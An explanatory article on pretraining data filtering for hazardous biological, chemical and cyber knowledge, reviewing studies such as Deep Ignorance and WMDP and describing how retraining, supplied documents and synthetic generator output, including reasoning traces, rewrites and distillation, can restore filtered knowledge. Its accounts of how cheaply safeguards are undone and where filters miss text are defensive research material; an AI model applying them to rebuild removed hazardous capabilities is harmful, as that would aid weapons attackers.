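# How synthetic training data can restore hazardous knowledge that filtering removed

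## What is filtered out of training data, and where does model-written text come in?

A large language model learns by predicting trillions of words of text, and its knowledge depends largely on what that text contains. Data filtering means removing documents or passages on a chosen subject before the model trains on them. Some developers filter out hazardous knowledge, meaning facts and skills that would materially help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Their filters work mostly on pages collected from the web, but much of today's training text comes from other models. Developers call this text synthetic data and the model that writes it a generator. If a generator learned hazardous material in training, its output can put that material back into the training data of a model whose developer had filtered it out.

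### The stages of training

Training happens in stages, each starting from the model that the previous stage produced. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives an unusually open account of these stages for six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages, and acquires most of its knowledge this way. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens at this stage, and four of the smaller ones on 22 trillion each. Mid-training, which some developers call annealing, continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully selected set of data. For the largest K2-Horizon model, this stage used about 1.9 trillion tokens, weighted towards long documents,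 reasoning, code, instructions and records of AI agents carrying out tasks.

Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant or agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a checker scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers also teach models to refuse dangerous requests during post-training.

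Training stages can overlap in the kinds of data they use. NVIDIA's report on its 550-billion-parameter model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), lists fine-tuning-style examples among the model's pretraining sources. Nearly 17% of K2-Horizon's pretraining corpus is worked problems with the reasoning spelled out. So a developer who wants to know what a model has learned from has to examine much more than the web pages.

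### Why developers filter

Refusal training changes a model's answers but leaves most of its knowledge in the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a 2023 observation by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath, and that a little further fine-tuning can revive them.

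A company that keeps its weights private can tolerate this to some extent, because it can screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model, so its developer cannot screen its use or recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer consistently undid existing protections. Some attackers would not need dangerous material to do this. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the safeguards used for comparison broke down after retraining on Wikitext, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles.

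Filtering keeps hazardous material out of the training data. If a model never learned that material, removing its refusals uncovers little. EleutherAI gives the example of bomb-making: a model with no knowledge of the subject would be of little use to a bomb-maker, even if it answered every question.

Besides filtering training data, developers can put safety classifiers around a model or try to remove knowledge after pretraining, which researchers call unlearning. But for models trained on biological sequences instead of prose, filtering has been the usual choice, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

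Filtering can also remove useful knowledge, because much hazardous knowledge is dual-use. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may want the same page. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concedes that filters are hard to get right for such material, because the behavior that reaches the user matters rather than the underlying capability. It still judges filtering the safer option while robust post-training safeguards are missing. Anyone with the weights and enough hazardous text can train the knowledge back in, so the realistic aim is tamper resistance, which means making that retraining long and expensive. EleutherAI hopes only that this will be enough against attackers who have little data.

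Most developers filter training data for quality, and many filter it for privacy or decency, so the word "filtering" in a technical report does not necessarily mean that hazardous knowledge was removed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes a safety filter for personal data and sexual content, and leaves detectors for "individual harms" to future work.

### How a filter works

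A pretraining corpus holds hundreds of millions of documents. That is too many for people to read, and processing them all with a large model takes a lot of compute. Developers therefore usually sort the documents first with a method that needs little compute, then sort more carefully.

O'Brien and colleagues built a filter of this kind for biology. They had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract characteristic terms from 24,453 scientific papers on worrying topics, which produced a blocklist of about 6,000 entries. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms. Roughly nine in ten documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training set. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned to tell worrying biology papers from ordinary biology and from general text. The classifier gave each document a probability, and the researchers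 discarded everything above a threshold. Running it took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

Each stage makes up for a weakness in the other. A word search takes almost no compute but cannot distinguish a weapons protocol from a news story about an outbreak. The classifier mostly can, but running it on all the data would take a lot of compute.

The filter can still miss hazardous text or remove harmless text. Raising recall, the share of hazardous text that the filter catches, usually means losing more harmless text. A developer who distrusts the classifier can drop it and discard every document that the blocklist flags. In the team's mid-training data, this stricter rule removed 9.36% of documents, compared with 4.96% with the classifier in place. The researchers chose to risk removing too much rather than too little.

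Filters like this recognize text that resembles their examples. The blocklist here came from scientific papers, and the classifier was trained on the same sort of papers along with some model-written text. The classifier's score on papers doesn't show how well it would recognize the same facts in a chatty dialogue or a chain of reasoning.

### Proxy knowledge and WMDP-Bio

To check whether a filter worked, researchers need to test the model on what the filter removed. They cannot do this openly with real weapons knowledge, since a public exam on building a pathogen would itself be a hazard. Instead, they test proxy knowledge, which is harmless expert knowledge closely related to the hazardous subject.

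The standard test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), introduced by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Each question covers a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of the knowledge that worried the team. Research on making known viruses more transmissible, for example, is a precursor to designing new ones. The chemistry questions stay near the edge of the sensitive area, and the cyberweapon questions cover components used mainly for offense. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled information.

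WMDP-Bio, the biology portion, has about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dual-use virology, the history of biological weapons and methods for reconstructing viruses from genetic sequence. Every question has four options, so random guessing should score around 25%.

Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They do not take a high score as proof that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. No score can confirm that a filter removed the hazardous knowledge itself, because the test only covers closely related knowledge. A filter could in principle remove one and leave the other. The advantage of testing related knowledge is that researchers can publish their data, filters and results, which they could hardly do with the hazardous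 material.

### What models write, and when other models train on it

A model that trains on a generator's output is called a student, and training a student to imitate another model is called distillation. Developers train students on generated text because good text on many subjects is scarce and a generator can produce as much as they can pay for.

Synthetic textbooks made training on model-written text famous. In 2023, Microsoft researchers trained phi-1, a small coding model, on filtered code and on textbook passages and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Synthetic text made up a large part of the training data for Phi-4, released in late 2024. Phi-4 has since generated several hundred billion tokens of cleaned or rephrased mathematics and code for Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to that model's public model card (NVIDIA, 2026). Textbook-style writing remains common. For K2-Horizon, OpenAI's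 open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B turned solved mathematics problems into 566 billion tokens of study guides.

Rewritten web pages now account for more text than textbooks do. The generator receives a page and rephrases it, reorganizes it, turns it into questions and answers, or translates it. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes using Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to rewrite pages from 110 snapshots of the web, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) says NVIDIA generated about 2.8 trillion tokens of translation for Indian languages alone, mostly with Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. NVIDIA used only a small part of that text to train the report's own model and is releasing the whole corpus for others to train on.

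Developers first used instruction pairs, each a request with a model answer, for fine-tuning, but now mix them into pretraining data too. The same is true of reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. The K2 Team had Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B solve about 250 million mathematics problems and pretrained on the resulting traces, which totaled more than 1.2 trillion tokens. The team reserved another 543 billion tokens of long programming solutions for mid-training.

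Developers can also use mid-training to teach a model a specialism. Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) did this for cybersecurity in *MiST*. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B to write paraphrases, textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer pairs from a small collection of expert sources, and these formed most of the mid-training corpus. After mid-training and the later stages, the smaller of their two models averaged 13.1 percentage points higher on cybersecurity tests than its starting model.

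Synthetic data is close to the norm in post-training. NVIDIA describes using "strong teacher models" to generate solutions, translations and records of agents at work. Distillation can also work without any text from the teacher. For the Nemotron 3.5 models, the student learned to match a larger model's next-token probabilities over a trillion tokens of training data. In on-policy distillation, which many developers now use at the end of post-training, the student writes the text and is corrected using the teacher's probabilities.

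About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's training text are synthetic, compared with a total corpus of 22 trillion for four of the K2-Horizon models. Its developers also reuse NVIDIA's web datasets, and about three quarters of what they kept from those is synthetic. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports over 8 trillion synthetic tokens generated for a mix of 20 trillion, most of them rephrased web text. It describes the methods but doesn't name the generators. NVIDIA's card for Nemotron 3 Ultra lists which models wrote each dataset. The generators come from at least six developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. K2-Horizon, Trinity and Nemotron all come from developers of open models, who publish more than most, so their figures may not hold for the whole industry. They do show that a model can now get 40% or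 more of its pretraining text from other models.

Developers check this text, but mainly for problems other than hazardous knowledge. The K2 Team removed documents that broke off early, fell into loops or contained stray formatting markers. They deliberately left most of the mathematics and code unverified because they reasoned that even a wrong answer comes with thousands of tokens of valid steps. NVIDIA discarded repetitive reasoning traces, and also some in which the teacher model's answers favoured particular political entities or national narratives. Nobody had asked for this slant, and NVIDIA discovered it by auditing the finished text.

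### A filtered corpus and a later addition

Suppose a developer's web crawl includes a page explaining a dangerous laboratory technique. A blocklist flags the page, a classifier scores it above the threshold, and the developer removes it before pretraining starts.

Months later, the same developer wants its model to reason better about science, so it adds a synthetic dataset made with the method NVIDIA used for *Nemotron 3 Nano*. A generator receives a passage from a scientific web page and writes a difficult graduate-level question inspired by it. The generator then answers the question in a fresh session, without the passage. NVIDIA trained on 4.3 million examples made this way, about 32 billion tokens, with answers from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507.

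The passages can all be harmless, and may even come from the filtered corpus. But the answers draw on what the generator learned in its own training, which in this example covered the whole web, including the page the developer removed. One of the questions touches on the technique. The generator answers it from memory, and its explanation enters the training set as a new document with no link to the deleted page.

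## How well does filtering keep knowledge out when no generator is involved?

A generator can only restore knowledge that the filter kept out. To measure how much a filter keeps out, researchers train otherwise identical models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and compare the results. This is expensive, so few groups have done it, and their models are far smaller than today's best.

### The Deep Ignorance models

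O'Brien and colleagues made the fullest public comparison, released in August 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and then 50 billion tokens in mid-training.

The team trained one model on all the data and another on data that had passed through a strong filter. This filter used only the blocklist and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. A weak filter also used the classifier, but only in mid-training. For the filtered models, the team repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

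The team found that a model could score 46% on WMDP-Bio just by picking the longest answer, so they made a stricter multiple-choice version that leaves out questions other language models had guessed from the options alone. They also made a fill-in version, in which the model doesn't see the options together and the researchers check which of the four answers it gives the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions. They used MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, to check general knowledge.

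| Model | Multiple choice | Fill-in | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |

With the strong filter, the model scored at chance on the fill-in questions but kept more than half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance on multiple choice. Multiple-choice options give clues even to a model that doesn't know the subject, so the fill-in score is probably the better measure of what the model had learned. The filter barely changed general knowledge, and part of the small drop on MMLU may be intended, because that exam includes virology.

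The choice of filter made little difference. The team tried the blocklist alone and the blocklist with the classifier at each of the two stages, in all four combinations. The average of the two biology scores stayed between 29.9% and 31.0%, compared with 39.7% for the unfiltered model.

All four combinations also filtered the mid-training data, so the scores don't measure what happens when a developer filters the web crawl and later adds billions of tokens of unscreened specialist text. In the closest experiment, the team added model-written documents containing false biology, which did not improve on filtering alone.

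Filtering worked for O'Brien and colleagues, but other researchers who removed toxic or generally harmful text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that the results differ because toxicity is a tendency, which a model can pick up without precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small subset of documents. If they are right, filtering suits hazardous knowledge well, but a small number of new documents might be enough to restore a missing fact.

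These were small models by current standards, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio. The models had no instruction training and were tested only on short questions. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a body of facts out of a model this size, but not how well it would work for a much larger model, which might infer some of those facts from related ones.

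### Results from other filters

In the same month, Anthropic reported a weaker effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, which is correct if one counts only the margin above the 25% expected from guessing. That margin fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, so about two thirds of it remained. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly.

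One of Anthropic's filters failed even though it included the classifier that had scored best in testing. The researchers had no labeled documents for comparing classifiers, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some, both harmful and harmless. Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, prompted with a description of what to flag, classified these documents best. It scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Running it on a whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers added it as a second step after a smaller classifier. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. The smaller classifier alone produced the drop to 30.8%.

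Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differed too much from the model-written ones used in the comparison. If so, a classifier's score on synthetic text is a poor guide to its performance on web pages. The reverse may also be true, which would matter to a developer who applies a web filter to a generator's output.

Both experiments removed whole documents. When a long, otherwise harmless page contains one hazardous paragraph, a document filter either deletes the whole page or keeps the paragraph. Models can learn even from short fragments. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English pages.

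*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests a finer method, in which a classifier marks individual tokens. In the stricter of two versions, a blank placeholder replaces each marked token, and the model is not trained to predict it. The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

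The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology but not in the other sciences. The 7,000-fold figure measures how inefficiently the model learned medicine from the remaining data, not the compute needed to teach it medicine afterwards, which is far lower.

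For both methods, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. This is encouraging, because larger models could have proved better at inferring the removed knowledge. The researchers still warn that the trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a great deal from the few examples that the filter misses.

In the same work, the researchers deliberately corrupted a share of their classifier's labels and found that even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by setting a stricter threshold, but this also removes more harmless text. The researchers also found that filtering achieves most of its effect early in training, so a developer could put dual-use material back later without starting again. They present this as a convenience for a company that wants a fuller version of the model for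 trusted users, but material put back by accident would restore the knowledge just as efficiently.

Models trained on biological sequences show a similar pattern. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports on filtering the training data of protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged.

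The gap between filtered and unfiltered models again widened with model size. From the smallest models to the largest, the filtered models' predictions of how mutations affect a protein improved 36% as much as the unfiltered models' did on viral proteins, and 99% as much on other proteins. When a filter removed only some viral families, the damage was mostly limited to those families. The models evidently relied on direct examples and did not readily generalize from one family to another. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes deserve little weight.

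In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson studied Evo 2, a genome model trained on data that excluded certain viruses. They found that, without any retraining, the model still held some predictive information about those viruses, though too little for easy misuse.

### How much retraining brings the knowledge back

The developer of an open-weight model also needs the knowledge to stay out once other people have the weights. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on 305 million tokens of biology papers like those the filter had removed, over about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models' biology scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, had suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering before retraining, but it failed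 much sooner during retraining. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

Stephen Casper, a co-first author of the work, said in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous…* (2025) that a filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This claim goes further than the experiment, which tested proxy knowledge and one range of retraining.

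The paper itself is more cautious, acknowledging that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers expected the shortage of good training text to be the bigger obstacle. Li and colleagues had spent more than $200,000 on the WMDP questions and datasets, and collecting hazardous material would require rarer expertise. If they are right, the protection depends mainly on how hard it is to get suitable text, which a generator that already has the knowledge can write.

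Computing power is a much smaller obstacle. A footnote in the protein-model study estimates that a retraining run like the one by O'Brien and colleagues would cost about $50. The study counts such a run as reversing the safeguard, but the filtered models were still behind after it, so $50 would buy only a partial recovery.

Retraining the protein models on the removed viral families restored nearly all of the lost ability. Even the 3-billion-parameter model returned to the unfiltered model's level in predicting viral sequences, for between $47 and $79 of computing. Larger models cost more to restore, and the researchers think the cost could become an obstacle for much larger ones. The retrained models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was tiny compared with the ability they regained.

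Further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which included none of the removed data, closed 63% of the largest filtered model's original gap in predicting viral mutations. An unfiltered model given the same training still did better, so filtering continued to have some effect. But a developer who checks a model only once, before its last round of training, could miss a removed ability that permitted data later strengthens.

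These costs exclude finding and preparing the data, which matters little for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. The protein result shows that filtering is weak when the missing data is easy to get. It does not apply directly to language models, because written knowledge about weapons may be much harder to assemble.

Evo 2, a genome model, also recovered some of the ability it had lost to filtering after Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) retrained it on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans (*Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*). GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering the training data of such models slows or deters adversaries but does not block them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls the method effective and selective, "but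 not necessarily durable". According to the institute, developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason for releasing weights openly, so its durability matters in practice.

The token-level experiments also found a smaller advantage for document filtering than O'Brien and colleagues did. They compared filtered models with one that had undergone unlearning after pretraining. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model to recover its medical knowledge, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues, who also used document filters, had found an advantage of more than tenfold over post-training safeguards. Neither figure refutes the other, because the studies differ in subjects, models and measures, but the durability of filtering can't be described by a single multiple.

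### Does the advantage come from the missing knowledge?

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) challenges the explanation for the Deep Ignorance result. It starts from the fact that many different sets of weights can compute exactly the same outputs, much as 2 × 12 and 4 × 6 both make 24. Two such versions of a model give identical answers until someone retrains them, but one may then learn much faster than the other because training adjusts the individual weights.

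The team retrained the released unfiltered and strongly filtered models on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps, then tested them on 100 held-out questions. With the weights as released, the unfiltered model reached 60.0% and the filtered model 45.3%. When the filtered model's weights were rewritten in a different but equivalent form, it reached 54.0%. The team could also slow the unfiltered model's learning, so that it reached only 42.7%, without changing what it knew at the start. They conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured is an artifact of how the weights are written.

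The test is too small to support all of that. Each result averages three runs that varied by several points, so 42.7% and 45.3% are effectively a tie. Even in its faster form, the filtered model finished six points behind the unfiltered model as released. Nobody tried speeding up the unfiltered model in the same way, so we can't compare the two models at their fastest, which is the comparison that matters most to an attacker. The retraining also used exam questions instead of scientific papers. WMDP-Bio has the shortcuts that O'Brien and colleagues found, so the models may partly have learned how to pick out a correct answer.

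The experiment shows that a model's resistance depends on more than its training data. An attacker can alter the published weights before retraining them, so a test of only the published version can overstate the protection.

Rosati and colleagues also prove a more general limit. If a filter catches every hazardous document and the remaining data is independent of what was removed, the model's weights hold no information about the removed documents, meaning that knowing the weights would not help anyone guess the documents' contents. This does not by itself show that the model would be slow to learn the missing material.

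This doesn't follow, because a model that holds no information about a task can still learn it in a single training step. One very simple model multiplies its input *x*, which is always +1 or −1, by an adjustable number *a*. The right answer is *x* itself. With *a* = 0, the model always outputs 0, which reveals nothing about the answer. Its error is ½(*a* − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at *a* = 0, so one training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1 and makes every answer correct.

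The example rules out a guarantee based only on the absence of information. Real language models are more complex than the example, and it does not show that filtered ones relearn quickly. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can still be useful, but say a guarantee would also have to limit how quickly an attacker can make progress through training.

### Hazardous text placed in front of the model

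A filtered model can also get missing knowledge from its input, without retraining. Its answers depend on both its weights and the text it is given, such as a question, an uploaded paper or web search results, but filtering affects only the weights. The model still learns general biology and how to find information in a passage, and it can apply both to a paper unlike anything in its training data.

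O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers like those the filter targeted. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert working alone and trivial for one with the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstracts. The test is limited, because finding an answer in a paragraph is much easier than turning a paper into a workable plan. But it shows that a model can use a fact missing from its weights as soon as someone provides it.

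Adding circuit breaking helped keep filtered models from using the abstracts, but no defense the researchers tried, including this one, withstood the abstracts combined with retraining.

A company that keeps its weights private could make some use of this weakness by offering a filtered model to everyone and connecting it to a library of dual-use research only for vetted users. The researchers who studied token-level filtering add that a filtered model would have to reason at length about unfamiliar material, which would give the company's monitoring systems more to examine. A company can't control access this way with an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model chooses what material to give it.

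In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues did not think that giving a filtered model a search tool would help attackers much. They reasoned in a footnote that anyone able to do this could use the tool without the model. Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work, rejected that argument in autumn 2026, writing that it was based too much on the chatbots of the time. He knows how to code, but he now gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. An attacker who could find and read the relevant papers unaided might also benefit from such agents.

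O'Brien also worried that he had made filtering look more effective than it is. He stands by the finding that filtering can prevent a model from learning a subject, but thinks the paper should have emphasized more that it is not enough for models that anyone can retrain or supply with documents. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable. He thinks a robust solution would stop an open-weight model from learning the hazardous material and also from reasoning about it when someone provides it. He believes this requires new science and that scaling up known methods will not be enough.

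## By what routes can a generator put the knowledge back?

In the experiments described so far, someone deliberately restored a filtered model's knowledge by retraining the model or putting a paper in its prompt. A generator can supply the same knowledge by accident while the developer is still training the model.

Suppose, as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject, that a developer wants a model that cannot explain how to dye cloth with indigo. Indigo powder does not dissolve in water, so a dyer stirs it into a vat with lime, which makes the water alkaline, and fruit sugar, which converts the indigo into a soluble, yellow-green form. The cloth soaks this up. When the dyer lifts the cloth out, oxygen in the air turns the dye back into solid blue indigo inside the fibers. The developer filters dyers' manuals, recipes and textile-chemistry papers out of the web crawl, but gets its generator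 from another company, which trained it on the unfiltered web, including the manuals.

The knowledge can return by five routes, and a single dataset may open several of them.

### Direct restatement

A developer can ask for text on a topic, and the generator writes it using information from its training data. *BeyondWeb* (DatologyAI, 2025) calls this approach, which uses an existing model "as a knowledge bank", generator-driven. For example, Mixtral 8x7B, a model from Mistral, wrote Cosmopedia, an open dataset of more than 39 million synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories, from prompts on topics taken from the web. If such a list of topics includes natural dyes, the generator writes a new chapter on indigo that replaces the one the filter deleted.

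Developers use textbooks of this kind in pretraining and mid-training, and question-and-answer pairs in mid-training and fine-tuning. They also try to cover each topic completely. For their cybersecurity model, Ovadia and colleagues showed the generator the questions it had already written and asked for others on aspects not yet covered, then repeated this once. They supplied source documents each time so that the generator would rely less on memory. Without those documents, the same procedure would gradually draw out whatever the generator remembers about indigo.

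The web crawl was filtered before any of this text existed. Running the same filter on the generated text helps only if it can detect the knowledge in its new form. To prepare their classifier for other formats, O'Brien and colleagues had a small Llama model rewrite each hazardous paper as a lecture transcript, an article and an exam, and added the results to the classifier's training data.

Their blocklist caught about 98% of the hazardous documents in their test sets. But those documents were papers, rewrites of those papers, and web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so the test could not reveal web pages that it missed. The blocklist also depends on scientific terms. A blocklist for indigo might include "leuco-indigo" and "sodium dithionite", but a chatty answer that tells a beginner to stir in lime and fruit sugar until the liquid turns yellow-green contains neither term.

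### Facts added while rewriting

Rewriting can also put knowledge back, even though the generator works from a page that has already passed the filter. Suppose a blogger describes a craft fair where a woman lifted a green cloth out of a vat and it turned blue. The filter keeps the page because nobody could learn to dye cloth from it. The developer then asks a generator to turn the page into a tutorial. A tutorial needs to list what was in the vat, and the generator can supply that missing detail from its own training.

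Common prompts encourage additions like this. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared a dozen prompts, including one for a "clear, step-by-step tutorial", one for a standalone list of questions and answers, and one for a continuation of the page in the same style, which consists entirely of new text. The method in *Recycling the Web* (2025) has a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reason about a page's purpose and the steps needed to achieve it before writing an improved version. A quality classifier then keeps the top 10%. Its developers trained it to give higher scores to text that resembles model-written instructions and posts from a forum for simple explanations, so it may well select the versions in which the generator explained the most.

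Generators can add material even without such a prompt. The generator in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) received no instructions on how to use the source text, and it learned to introduce new content while staying on topic. It turned a page about a San Diego café into one comparing the city's coffee culture with New York's.

*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) offers some evidence that knowledge added by a generator reaches the student. Yu and Xiong trained a small model to rewrite text faithfully and compared it with a much larger generator that wrote question-and-answer pairs without that constraint. Students trained on the question-and-answer data scored higher on world knowledge than those trained on the faithful rewrites (0.230 compared with 0.212, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but did worse overall. Yu and Xiong think much of the gain from the question-and-answer data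 came from the generator's own knowledge. The format could also explain part of it, since many of the tests were also questions and answers.

Some developers now reward faithfulness during the generator's training. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) does so explicitly to keep the generator's own knowledge out of the text. Such rewards reduce additions but don't rule them out. Yu and Xiong's rewards allow a rewrite to be 25% longer than its source if its structure matches and its meaning is similar enough. To check the results, they counted how many of the source's key points the rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted. That count misses any point the rewrite added, and a rewrite with one extra sentence about lime could pass all of these tests.

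There is also evidence that rewriting depends little on what the generator knows. Niklaus and colleagues found no general benefit from generators with more than 1 billion parameters, although a 4-billion-parameter generator beat the 1-billion one when the prompt asked for reasoning and planning first. DatologyAI found little benefit beyond 3 billion. A developer can therefore use a small generator, which has probably memorized fewer rare facts. But both teams measured average scores on general tests, which would hardly change if a few pages in a million gained a dyeing recipe.

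Developers use most rewritten text in pretraining. A developer who filtered the source pages may see no reason to filter the rewrites, especially if each rewrite's records list an approved page as its source.

### Steps spelled out in reasoning traces

A generator's short answer can leave out most of the knowledge in its reasoning trace, but the student trains on both. For example, a generator asked why indigo-dyed cloth turns blue in the air might answer "because oxygen makes the dye insoluble again". In the trace, it might first recall how the vat works, list the usual ingredients, consider whether soda could replace lime, and reject an alternative that damages wool.

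Developers value traces for this detail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how the company Reflection turned derivations in research papers into problems and withheld the results, which "surfaces specialized intermediate steps that research writing tends to skip". This is a clear benefit for most science. In a hazardous subject, however, the missing steps may be what makes a published paper hard to follow in practice, and a filter applied to the paper cannot remove steps that the paper leaves out.

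Traces are most common in mid-training and fine-tuning, but they are also used earlier. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) describes methods that infer the thinking behind ordinary web text and train models on both together, using up to 100 billion tokens.

A filter that checks only the question or the final answer misses the reasoning between them. A trace could work through the whole vat recipe and end in a refusal, and such a filter would count it as safe. Filtering the whole trace is better but still difficult. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier reads text in chunks of up to about 8,000 tokens, so two sentences on the vat may barely change the score of a chunk that is otherwise about oxygen. Traces are also full of guesses, corrections and abandoned ideas, unlike the finished papers the classifier was trained on.

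### Harmless fragments that add up

Suppose one synthetic answer explains that indigo does not dissolve in water, and another, about gardening, mentions that lime makes water alkaline. A chemistry exercise shows that fruit sugar can act as a reducing agent, and a history lesson describes dyers airing their cloth. None of these is a dyeing recipe, so a sensible filter would keep them all, but together they cover most of what there is to know about dyeing with indigo.

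Fragments like these also exist on the web, but a generator can make the problem worse by systematically filling gaps and connecting the pieces. Reflection arranged its scientific topics in a knowledge graph, a map of subjects and the links between them, and used it to find topics with too little coverage. It also used the graph to pick related ideas and combine them into problems in which each step depends on the one before. If a filter left dye chemistry with too little coverage, the same procedure would mark it as a gap to fill.

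A generator can put hazardous knowledge back through a set of documents that are each harmless. This can happen at any stage of training but is most likely in mid-training, where developers work hardest on coverage. Filters judge documents one at a time, and no threshold solves the problem, because a filter strict enough to catch these documents would also have to remove ordinary chemistry.

How much a student model can assemble from fragments is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model trained on plenty of general biology but still scored at chance on the fill-in biology questions, so scattered background knowledge was not enough for a model of that size. A larger student, or one trained on problems that already combine the fragments, might do better.

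### Next-token probabilities

In distillation on probabilities, the student can learn a fact that appears in no document. At each position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Suppose the text so far reads "To dissolve the indigo, the dyer adds". The student gives "salt" a probability of 60%, "vinegar" 35% and "lime" 5%. The teacher gives "lime" 90% and the others 5% each. Training makes the student more likely to predict "lime", even if the next word in the text is "salt". These numbers are invented, but the effect is general.

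The text can come from a filtered corpus, as it might when a developer distills during pretraining. In on-policy distillation, which comes at the end of post-training, the student writes the text itself. Reflection used this method to merge two specialized versions of its own model into Beam. For each token the student wrote, the training software computed

Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)],

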